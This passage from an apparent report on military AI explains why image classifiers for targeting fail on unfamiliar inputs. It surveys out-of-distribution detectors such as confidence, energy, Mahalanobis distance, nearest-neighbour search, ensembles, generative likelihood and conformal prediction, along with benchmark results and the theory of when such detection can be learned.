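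Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, took the other side. She wanted people to make the decision but AI to speed up the analysis before it. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in half an hour at most, so every minute saved in classifying it and working out its flight path gives the president more time to think.

CSET's distinction helps to separate these arguments. Mineiro's case is fairly strong for tracking missiles, because missiles in flight obey physical laws and test launches provide data on them. It is much weaker for judging whether an opponent's troop movements signal a coming nuclear attack. Scharre also said that AI can't respond to novel conditions, which is too sweeping now that general-purpose models often solve problems that are new to them. But the missing data are a problem for testing as well as training, because nobody can measure a model's error rate in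 real nuclear crises, however capable it is.

### Known unknowns

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Arthur Holland Michel (2021) argues that some failures of autonomous systems are certain to occur, although nobody can say in advance what they will be. An autonomous system needs data that match the data used in its development and testing. Battlefields are harsh, change quickly and contain people who actively interfere, so they will always produce more variety than any sample collected beforehand. Some inputs will therefore fall outside the sample, and some of those will cause errors. Testers can't list these errors in advance because the inputs that cause them are missing from the tests.

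In an example from Popular Science, soldiers know to watch for a camera mistaking trees for civilians if tests have revealed that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, and this never happened in testing, they have no reason to doubt it until the shooting is over. The same problem applies to decision support. Holland Michel gave the magazine the hypothetical example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers relying on that rating might have no time to check it.

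A system can still fail after a perfect test result. If it makes no errors on 3,000 test images, its true error rate on similar images is probably below 0.1%. At 50,000 images a day, that could still mean up to 50 errors.

The argument doesn't show how often or how seriously systems will fail, and people make unforeseen mistakes too. The systems' failures can also seem less predictable than they are. Planners could have expected snow and wrecked tanks in the war in Ukraine. They couldn't have listed every combination of weather, damage and viewing angle, but they could have tested for the obvious ones.

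### What wider data and retraining can achieve

Pierson is much more optimistic. She calls computer vision "mature" and blames its limited military use mainly on institutions. She says approval processes freeze models that need continual updates as conditions change. On this view, distribution shift is a maintenance problem that armed forces could manage if they organised for it.

Ukraine provides the best evidence for her position. US staff gathered more satellite images, including images of the long line of Russian tanks heading to Kyiv, and asked companies to improve their algorithms. Bateman and Manson describe retraining overnight, and Manson told The Wire China that detection scores started to rise again. By May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly using Maven to send possible targets to Ukraine, according to Kraus. On its busiest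 day, the corps sent 267.

This shows that a failing system can become useful within months, but not how accurate it became. Neither account gives a score after retraining, and a count of targets includes any misidentified ones. The tank column was also an unusually good source of training images, because many vehicles of known origin were in the open. *Point, click, destroy* estimates that a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images, and developers may not get that many if an opponent hides its equipment well.

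Retraining for a narrow task can be faster. ExecutiveGov reported that the US Army's 4th Infantry Division spent a week training models to recognise old vehicles that it uses as targets. Its commander said the models performed well on single targets, and that tests on several at once were still to come. But the vehicles were wrecks on the division's own range, and nobody was trying to hide them.

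Researchers are also building broader datasets. According to Zhou and colleagues, algorithms now score so highly on a standard radar dataset from 1995, with 14,557 images of ten vehicle types, that it is no longer very useful for judging real-world performance. A newer dataset has 194,324 images of 40 types. It should make tests more demanding and training more varied, but it can't include vehicles that nobody has imaged with radar.

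The evidence on large pretrained models is mixed. Pretraining improved calibration in Roschewitz and colleagues' tests, but it didn't prevent the sharp drop in accuracy under cloud cover that Lehmann and colleagues measured. For radar, Zhou and colleagues warn that pretraining on ordinary photographs may miss features specific to radar images, which can make it harder to adapt a model to new targets or sensors.

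All these remedies work better with time to collect and label images. Manson told The Wire China that this matters most in the opening days of a war, when commanders want AI to speed up their operations but the algorithms may not yet suit the terrain or the enemy's weapons.

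## How can a system detect that an input is unlike its training data?

Retraining takes time, and meanwhile a system may receive many images unlike those it learned from. An *OOD detector* should warn the user about them. It scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. It doesn't need the correct labels, so it can run during a mission, before anyone has checked the system's answers. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that examine the raw input, the network's internal features or its output.

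### Thresholds and AUROC

A detector's *false-alarm rate* is the share of familiar inputs that it flags, and its *miss rate* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it doesn't flag. Suppose three familiar images score 1, 2 and 4 for unfamiliarity, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. If the detector flags every image that scores above 2.5, it catches both unfamiliar images but also flags a familiar one. Raising the threshold to 4.5 eliminates the false alarm, but the detector then misses the unfamiliar image that scored 3.

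Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. They call this figure "FPR95", for false positive rate, because they count "familiar" as the positive answer.

Another common measure, *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The five images above form six such pairs, and the unfamiliar image scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones with too many false alarms to be practical, so a detector with a good AUROC can still miss most unfamiliar inputs at the threshold a unit would use.

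### Confidence and energy

The simplest detector uses the confidence score that the classifier already produces and flags an input when

$$\max_c P(y=c \mid x)$$

is low. This costs almost nothing. It assumes that unfamiliar inputs usually get lower confidence than familiar ones, even if their confidence is still high.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that networks are often less confident on inputs unlike their training data. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on pure noise, which would look convincing to a user. But real digits usually scored even higher, so confidence separated them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The method did worse on text. For a network trained to label words in newspaper articles by part of speech, confidence separated those articles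 from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but from blog posts, which are closer to newspaper style, with only 0.61.

As the harvester example showed, confidence leaves out how high or low the logits are overall. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information, called the *energy*:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{k} e^{z_c(x)}$$

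A two-class classifier might give one input logits of 10 and 0, and another logits of 1 and −9. The difference is 10 in both cases, so softmax gives both inputs a confidence of 0.99995. Their energies, however, are about −10 and −1. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so a detector flags inputs with high energy as unfamiliar. A threshold of −5 would flag only the second input.

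The log of the confidence score equals the energy plus the largest logit. In this example, adding the largest logit almost exactly cancels the difference in energy between the two inputs. Liu and colleagues give a real case where a network's confidence was 1.0 on a photograph from a familiar class and 0.99 on a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Energy takes as little computation as confidence and works on a network that is already trained. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, Liu and colleagues reduced the average miss rate from 51% to 33% by replacing confidence with energy. But energy did worse on pictures of textures, where the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.85.

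It also relies on unfamiliar inputs producing smaller logits, which they don't always do. In the earlier example with one measurement $x$ and logits of $x$ and $-x$, the energy is about −1.1 at the edge of the training data and −10 at $x = 10$. An energy detector would rate the input at 10 as more familiar than anything in the training data.

### Distance from the training examples

Other detectors compare an input's features with those of the training examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies. They compute the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and one matrix $\Sigma$, the covariance, which records how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

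$$D^2(x) = \min_c \,(G(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(G(x)-\mu_c)$$

If the features vary independently, the score is the sum of each feature's squared difference from the class average, divided by that feature's variance. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 10, and an image differs from the class average by 5 on both. The steadier feature adds 25 to the score and the more variable one adds 0.25.

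The calculation is fast and requires storing only the averages and the matrix. It assumes that each class's features form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Engineers can add a class by computing its average features and updating the matrix, without retraining the network. An army could add a newly photographed launcher this way, provided that the existing features distinguish it from other vehicles.

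Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real features failed a statistical test for the bell shape. Their own method makes no assumption about shape. It measures how far a new input is from its *k*-th nearest training example, where *k* is a number the engineer chooses. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, set out the procedure for a reference set of $n$ familiar images and a chosen false-alarm rate $\alpha$:

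1. Pass each reference image through the network and divide its list of features by the list's length as a vector, so that $z_i = G(x_i)/\lVert G(x_i)\rVert$.
2. For each $z_i$, find the distance $d_i$ to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other reference images.
3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest. The threshold $T$ is the distance in position $\lfloor(1-\alpha)n\rfloor$, which is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile.
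4. Normalise the features of a new image in the same way and find the distance to its *k*-th nearest reference image. If this distance is greater than $T$, flag the image. Otherwise accept it.

With 10,000 reference images and $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is the 9,900th smallest distance. Setting it requires only familiar images, so $\alpha$ controls the rate of false alarms but not the rate of misses, which depends on what the unfamiliar images are.

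Rainey and colleagues, who work at US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, tested the procedure on a network for radar images of vehicles. With $\alpha$ at 1%, it flagged between 1.0% and 1.7% of new images similar to the training data. It flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of noise.

The method has to store the features of every reference image and search through them each time it checks a new image. Sun and colleagues say that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images, although a small drone may not have enough memory to store that many images' features. The method also assumes that unfamiliar objects have unusual features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) disputes both this assumption and the assumption that unfamiliar objects make a network less confident.

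No distance measure was best in all of Sun and colleagues' tests. On one network, the nearest-neighbour method missed an average of 29% of unfamiliar images, and the Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. The Mahalanobis distance did better on images of house numbers, missing 9% compared with 28% for the nearest-neighbour method, but worse on photographs of places, missing 84% compared with 48%.

### Disagreement among networks

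Networks trained from different random seeds can agree on familiar images and disagree on unusual ones, as the experiments on underspecification showed. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, use this as a warning sign. Their ensembles have five networks by default. For $M$ networks, they define disagreement as

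$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} KL\bigl(p_m(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_E(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$, $p_E$ is the average, and $KL$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical.

Suppose three networks give "tank" 99% and two give "truck" 99%. Each network's confidence is high, but the average for "tank" is only about 60%, and the disagreement is about 3.1. If all five gave "tank" 99%, the disagreement would be zero.

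An ensemble of five needs about five times the computing and memory of a single network. It also usually classifies familiar images more accurately. In a test on ImageNet, five networks together had an error rate of 19.1%, compared with 22.2% for one.

The method assumes that the networks make different mistakes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then gave it letters. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. If every network in a target classifier has learned that a long tube means "tank", they may all agree that a harvester is a tank.

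### The probability of the input

A more direct approach is to train a model to estimate $p(x)$, the probability of the input itself, and flag improbable inputs. This requires a separate *generative model*, which learns what the training images look like instead of how to label them. Low probability seems close to a definition of unfamiliarity, and the estimate doesn't depend on the features a classifier uses.

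*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) shows that using a generative model's probability estimates to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. A model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated images of house numbers as more probable than new photographs of the familiar classes. Probability was measured in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value in an image, with fewer bits meaning higher probability. The house numbers needed 2.39 on average and the new photographs 3.46. Two other types of generative model had the same problem.

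Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result partly to the variance of the images. House-number pictures tend to be plainer, and a model can assign plain images a high probability even when its training data contains nothing like them. It might also assign a high probability to a frame full of fog.

A detector that flags only improbable inputs can miss unfamiliar ones. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. But someone who saw 1,000 heads would rightly suspect a different coin, because a typical sequence has about 600. Some newer detectors therefore test whether an input is typical of the training data instead of whether its probability is high.

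A typicality test helps in some cases. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.09 for one probability-based method on the same photographs and house numbers, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, and 0.87 for a typicality test. But when the unfamiliar images were photographs of other everyday objects, the typicality test scored only 0.55. The probability-based method also needed 1,000 passes through a network for each image, compared with one for a Mahalanobis detector.

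### Training on sample outliers

All the methods so far can work without examples of unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can also collect some and train the network to treat them differently. Liu and colleagues add this penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L_{energy} = \mathbb{E}_{in}\bigl[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{in})^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{out}\bigl[\max(0,\,m_{out}-E(x))^2\bigr]$$

The first term penalises familiar images with energy above a limit $m_{in}$, and the second penalises outliers with energy below a limit $m_{out}$, so training pushes the energies of the two groups apart. The outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images, excluding any that also appeared in the familiar datasets. The average miss rate fell from 33% to 3.3%, and accuracy on familiar images stayed about the same.

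The result depends on the choice of outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution to this training problem is equivalent to a classifier that separates the familiar data from the sample outliers. The training gives this classifier no information about a third kind of image. Hein and colleagues' remedy, which trained on noise, had the same limitation. An army could easily collect pictures of harvesters and buses, but not of a launcher that an opponent has kept hidden.

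### Single inputs and gradual drift

A detector that examines one image at a time can miss a change that is obvious across many images. Suppose a drone unit processes 10,000 images a day with a detector that has a 1% false-alarm rate. The unit would expect about 100 flags a day, and usually between 80 and 120 if the images were independent. If a light haze then raises the flag rate to 2%, the detector still accepts 98% of the images, but 200 flags in a day would be very unlikely at the original rate.

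Noticing such a change is called *drift detection*. Engineers can track the number of flags, the average confidence, the average features or the share of images in each class, and compare them with the training data or an earlier period. Consecutive frames from one flight look alike, so this simple calculation underestimates how much the daily count varies. Comparing the count with those from ordinary days of flying would give a more realistic range.

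Drift detection can also find changes that involve no unfamiliar images. If a unit moves from a desert to a port, every image may resemble something in the training data, but the proportions of different kinds of images may be very different. As in the example of oblique and overhead views, this change in proportions alone can greatly reduce accuracy.

Drift monitoring can't replace checking individual inputs. One harvester among 10,000 images wouldn't noticeably change the average, and a change that shows up only after a day of flying is detected too late for decisions made that morning. Rainey and colleagues add that commercial drift tools examine the data but not the model, although some drift doesn't affect the model's performance. Neither drift monitoring nor checking individual inputs can detect a building that has changed use but looks the same.

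### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives the user a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Under certain conditions, it guarantees how often the set contains the correct label. It works with any classifier and adds little computation.

Engineers set aside $n$ labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on. For each one, they compute a score that is high when the classifier gave the correct label a low probability:

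$$s_i = 1 - P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

They choose an error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the score in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the cutoff $q$. For a new input, the set contains every label to which the model assigns a probability of at least $1-q$.

With 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is the 900th score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. An image with 55% for "tank", 40% for "truck" and 5% for "artillery" would get the set "tank or truck". An analyst learns more from this set than from the label "tank" alone, and sets built this way will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time.

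The guarantee comes from how the scores rank. If the new example comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, because a poor classifier produces larger sets.

But it does require the examples to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Under distribution shift, the new examples differ systematically from the old ones. If the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability on images from a new sensor, more of their scores will exceed the cutoff, and the sets will contain the correct label less than 90% of the time. How much less depends on the shift, and the method gives no warning. The classifier has no correct label for the harvester. With 95% confidence in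 "tank", the set would contain only "tank", and the result would look certain.

Even without shift, the guarantee applies only to the average over all inputs. If nine-tenths of the images are oblique and the rest are overhead, sets that are right 95% of the time for oblique images and 45% of the time for overhead ones are still right 90% of the time overall.

Some versions can restore the guarantee under covariate shift by giving more weight to examples that resemble the new inputs, but engineers need to know how much more common each kind of input has become. Other versions adjust the cutoff after mistakes, which requires correct labels soon after each answer. A unit that has just received a new sensor is unlikely to have that information or those labels.

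### Results on far and near inputs

*OpenOOD*, a widely used benchmark, divides unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), images into two groups. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes *near-OOD* images as showing new classes that resemble the familiar ones, and *far-OOD* images as differing substantially in content or style. For a classifier of military vehicles, a new launcher on a truck chassis would be near-OOD and a photograph of a fish would be far-OOD.

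*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares many methods on a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The table gives AUROC and, in brackets, the percentage of unfamiliar images the detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Method | Far | Near |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.85 (51%) | 0.76 (66%) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.74 (63%) | 0.55 (85%) |
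| Nearest neighbours | 0.90 (34%) | 0.71 (71%) |
| Bounding boxes | 0.95 (22%) | 0.79 (66%) |
| SCALE | 0.97 (17%) | 0.81 (60%) |

The bounding-box method records the range of the network's internal values on training images and checks how far a new image falls outside it. SCALE adjusts these internal values before computing an energy score from the network's outputs. Every method did worse on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, and even the best missed 60% of them. On these images, the network's confidence in its prediction was a better signal than the nearest-neighbour method.

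How well a detector works on near and far images depends partly on which features it uses. The early layers of a network respond to simple patterns such as textures, which often differ from the training data in far images but are similar to it in near ones. When the bounding-box detector for a network with 100 classes used more of the early layers, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.90 on far images but fell from 0.80 to 0.77 on near images.

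A detector that works on one network can also fail on another. ASH, which removes or changes some of a network's internal values, had an AUROC of 0.96 on far images with the network in the table, but only 0.52 and 0.45 with two transformer networks. A buyer therefore can't assume that a published result applies to the network in their own system.

Larger pretrained networks have improved the results. Barkley and colleagues applied a Mahalanobis detector to the features of DINOv3 models without changing the models or using class labels. DINOv3 is a family of image models trained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures. On near images for 200 ImageNet classes, AUROC rose from 0.71 with the smallest model to 0.80 with the middle one and 0.89 with the largest. A much more complicated detector scored 0.61, 0.83 and 0.88, so the choice of method mattered less as the model grew. However, the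 training collection may well have included the supposedly unfamiliar objects, and it is less likely to include a secret weapon.

The hardest recent test comes from Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They found 655 ImageNet test photographs of objects that belong to none of the dataset's 1,000 classes but had been mislabelled as one of them. For example, a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, was labelled as an electric ray. These images are unusually difficult to detect as unfamiliar because people had already confused them with familiar classes.

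With one strong network, the best of 21 detectors for each test missed 1.2% of plant photographs, 16.9% of an earlier set of images similar to the training data, and 65.0% of the new set. The best AUROC on the new set was 0.84, which makes detection look more reliable than the miss rate does.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare images with written labels, which can include extra labels for things outside the known classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 on textures and 0.84 on near images with this approach. In Rozumnyi's tests on the new set, eight models missed an average of 78% without extra labels. The average fell to 59% when a language model supplied about 20 lookalikes for each class, and to 14% when the models had the correct names of the unfamiliar objects.

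So these models could usually distinguish the objects once they had the right words to compare. A developer could add "combine harvester" and other farm machinery to a target classifier's list in advance, but couldn't add the name of a weapon they don't know exists. Most current detectors are also designed for classifying whole images. Dario and colleagues note that very few are designed for *object detection*, the harder task of finding and labelling several objects in one picture, which software for drone footage has to do.

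## Why do detectors of unfamiliar inputs miss dangerous errors?

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors measure the wrong thing, and that a better formula won't fix this. The user wants to know whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Distance-based detectors instead measure whether the input's features are unusual, and confidence-based detectors measure how uncertain the network is about which label to choose. These measurements often match the answer the user wants, which is why detectors work at all, but a network can learn its task well even if they don't.

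### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. A Mahalanobis detector separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had only needed to distinguish cats from machines, and the features it had learned for cats also fitted dogs. In a similar test, a network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with almost the same confidence as it gave real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

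Detectors fail easily in tests on networks with two or three classes, because such networks learn few features. Li and colleagues therefore also examined four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a simple classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector never has examples of the unfamiliar images it will meet. Even with this advantage, the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder sets of images. The oracle could draw only flat boundaries and used only features from the network's last layer, so a curved boundary or an earlier layer might separate more images. Calling the remaining error irreducible, as Li and colleagues do, is therefore a little too strong.

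The features often contain the information needed to recognize an unfamiliar input, but the detector has no way to identify it. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best distinguished a particular set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one set made detection worse on others. A developer who tuned a detector to flag harvesters could make it less likely to flag a new launcher.

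Confidence has a different flaw, which is that it can be low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label would be right and the network's confidence is low. Confidence and similar scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar objects. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images missed an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. Likewise, a confidence-based detector could raise an alarm over a tank parked next to a truck but miss a lone harvester.

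Several popular remedies leave this mismatch in place:

- **An extra "other" class.** Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Disagreement among models.** As the amount of familiar training data grows, the models that fit it become more alike. They therefore disagree less, even about unfamiliar inputs. In a small experiment with a method that weighs many possible models, detection got worse as the training set grew.
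- **Training on sample outliers.** This improved the detection of most new classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Training had taught the network to be unsure about anything that looked odd.

The last result matters for armed forces, which still need the system to recognise a tank in snow.

### The radar-image study

The closest test to military use is the radar study by Rainey and colleagues, which tested whether a detector's flags show when a classifier is likely to be wrong. The study used pairs of radar images covering ten types of military vehicle. Each pair had one real image and one careful simulation of the same vehicle from the same position.

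Rainey and colleagues trained 50 networks on 806 simulated images, changing only the random starting weights. Networks trained on the plain simulations were only 11% to 26% accurate on real images. Adding strong random noise to the training images raised this to between 73% and 92%, presumably because it trained the networks to ignore the background. The researchers chose the noise level by checking accuracy on some of the real images, so the accuracies on real images may be slightly too high.

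They then applied the nearest-neighbour detector, set to a 1% false-alarm rate on noisy simulated images like those used in training. The table shows the results for two of the four networks they examined closely. Of the 50 networks, A had the lowest accuracy on the real images used to choose the noise level, and D had the highest.

| Images | Network | Share flagged | Accuracy when flagged | Accuracy when not flagged |
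|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without noise (1,345) | A | 66% | 98% | 99% |
| | D | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| Real, similar viewing angle (1,345) | A | 30% | 52% | 76% |
| | D | 32% | 78% | 92% |
| Real, higher viewing angle (114) | A | 88% | 25% | 36% |
| | D | 96% | 80% | 100% |

The detector was right to flag the simulated images without noise as unfamiliar, because they were much cleaner than the training images. But the networks classified them very well. If an army had discarded every image that the detector flagged for network D, it would have lost 1,135 correct answers to avoid 83 wrong ones.

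On real images from a similar viewing angle, undetected errors were the more serious problem. The detector accepted 939 images as familiar to network A, but the network misclassified about 24% of them, so 223 of its 417 errors came without a warning. Still, all four networks were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on the images in this set that the detector flagged than on those it accepted. An analyst with time to check only some of the images would therefore do better to start with the flagged ones.

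When images were taken from a higher angle, about 30 degrees instead of 13.5 to 17.5, the detector flagged most of them for both networks. Network A classified a quarter of its flagged images correctly and network D four-fifths, so an operator who saw only the flags could not have told a nearly useless classifier from a fairly good one. Accuracy at this angle ranged from about 11% to 96% across all 50 networks, even though they differed only in their starting weights, which is another case of underspecification. The share of images that the detector accepted as familiar had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02).

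That last set has only 114 images and two vehicle types, so a network that confused one type with something else would lose about half its accuracy. For two of the networks, the "not flagged" column is based on only 14 and 5 images. Sampling error for a network near the average is roughly nine percentage points either way, far too little to explain a range from 11% to 96%. The networks therefore do differ, although the spread could be narrower with more vehicle types.

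The study is also limited because its networks were small by current standards and its detailed results cover only one detector, although Rainey and colleagues say that another method led to a similar conclusion. They conclude that an input can be *in-task* without being in-distribution, and that their detector is not a good proxy for whether a network can still do its job.

### What can a detector learn from familiar data alone?

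A detector usually learns only from familiar examples, but it has to separate them from inputs it has never seen. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this is possible in principle. They call detection learnable if some training procedure approaches the best achievable error rate as the number of familiar examples grows. The same procedure has to succeed for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

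Their first result is that no procedure can do this if every combination is allowed. The difficulty comes from overlap, where the same input could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose a detector uses one measurement. Familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar ones between 0.5 and 1.5. Everything above 1 is unfamiliar, but inputs between 0.5 and 1 could be either. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the best policy is to accept this middle range as familiar, which gives an error rate of 5%. If 90% are unfamiliar, accepting it gives an error rate of 45%, while flagging it gives 5%. The training data contains only familiar inputs, so the detector can't learn from it which policy is right.

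Fang and colleagues also proved that removing the overlap is not always enough. Limiting the complexity of an ordinary classifier's boundaries, as measured by the VC dimension, normally guarantees that it can learn from enough examples. The same limit does not guarantee this for detectors, because unfamiliar inputs may lie in any gap between the familiar ones. Their *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that similar limits apply when success is measured by AUROC.

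These worst-case results rule out a universal detector, but they don't show how often a particular detector will fail. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection can be learned, including for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They recommend designing different detectors for different situations.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection may not be learnable even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the detector can be arbitrarily complex. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is at least some fixed distance from all the familiar ones. A detector can then accept anything closer than that to a training example, since nothing unfamiliar can be so close. With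 enough examples, almost every familiar input will have one nearby.

A nearest-neighbour detector does something close to this, which helps explain why such detectors do well on fish and badly on near misses. The guarantee depends on a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the features the detector uses. A new launcher on a familiar truck chassis may leave almost no gap. Network features may also remove a gap that exists in the original pictures, as they did for the dogs and cats.

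### Why generative models rate foreign images as probable

Generative models don't depend on a classifier's features, but they can rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model trained on images of animals and vehicles rated house numbers as more probable than the kinds of images it was trained on. A model trained on house numbers did not make the reverse error. The effect appeared throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it.

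Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the result through *entropy*, which measures how varied and unpredictable a set of images is. For images from a source $Q$ and a model $p_\theta$, the average cost of encoding an image is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\bigl[\log p_\theta(x)\bigr] = H(Q) + KL(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The model rates images as more probable when the sum of their entropy, $H(Q)$, and a penalty for the mismatch between the images and the model is lower. Suppose familiar images have an entropy of 3.4 bits per colour value and a penalty of 0.1, for a total of 3.5. Unfamiliar images could have a larger penalty of 1.4 but an entropy of only 1.0, for a total of 2.4. The model would then rate the unfamiliar images as more probable, despite the greater mismatch.

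Kim and Yoon tested this by adding slight random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. A detector that had almost always ranked the house numbers as more familiar than pictures of animals and vehicles soon separated the two groups almost perfectly. The noise did not change what the pictures showed, so the detector's ranking must have depended mostly on how complicated they were.

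In use, nobody knows in advance which images need the extra noise, so Kim and Yoon add more noise to images whose features are less like those of the training images. This works on their benchmarks, but it works about as well when they discard the image and give the model only the noise. The useful information therefore comes from comparing features, and the method should miss the same kinds of errors as other feature-based detectors.

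A better generative model would not necessarily solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that probability density depends on how one describes the data. Suppose the density of vehicle lengths is 0.2 per metre at 2 metres and 0.1 per metre at 10 metres, so the longer vehicle looks more unusual. If an engineer records the logarithm of length instead, the densities for the same vehicles become 0.4 and 1.0, and the shorter vehicle looks more unusual.

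A detector needs to compare how likely an input is among unfamiliar things with how likely it is among familiar ones, but a generative model supplies only the second probability. Li and colleagues give an example in which a single measurement averages 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it scores very low values as just as abnormal as very high ones. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, gives 0.92, because it scores only high values as abnormal. But someone would have chosen the wrong model only if they already knew where the unfamiliar inputs lay.

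Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an input's probability is the best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs if those are spread evenly over all possible inputs. That assumption may be reasonable for random sensor faults, but it is a poor one for enemy vehicles, which mostly resemble other vehicles.

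Detectors built on newer generative models have similar trouble. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images. A detector can add noise to a picture, let the model clean it up and measure how far the result is from the original, assuming that the model restores familiar pictures more accurately. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on ImageNet often accurately restored textures it had never seen, so it failed badly at detecting them, though it did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves that a model can restore unfamiliar pictures more accurately than familiar ones when the unfamiliar pictures are easy enough to clean up. It adds a second signal, which measures how strongly the model's internal features respond to small changes in the input. Combining the two signals raised average AUROC by about six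 percentage points over the strongest earlier method.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed fixing this with a typicality test of the kind described earlier. Li and colleagues object that someone still has to choose which properties of an input to test. An image could have typical average brightness but very untypical contrast, for example, and the right choice depends on which unfamiliar inputs will turn up.

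### Opponents who want to look familiar

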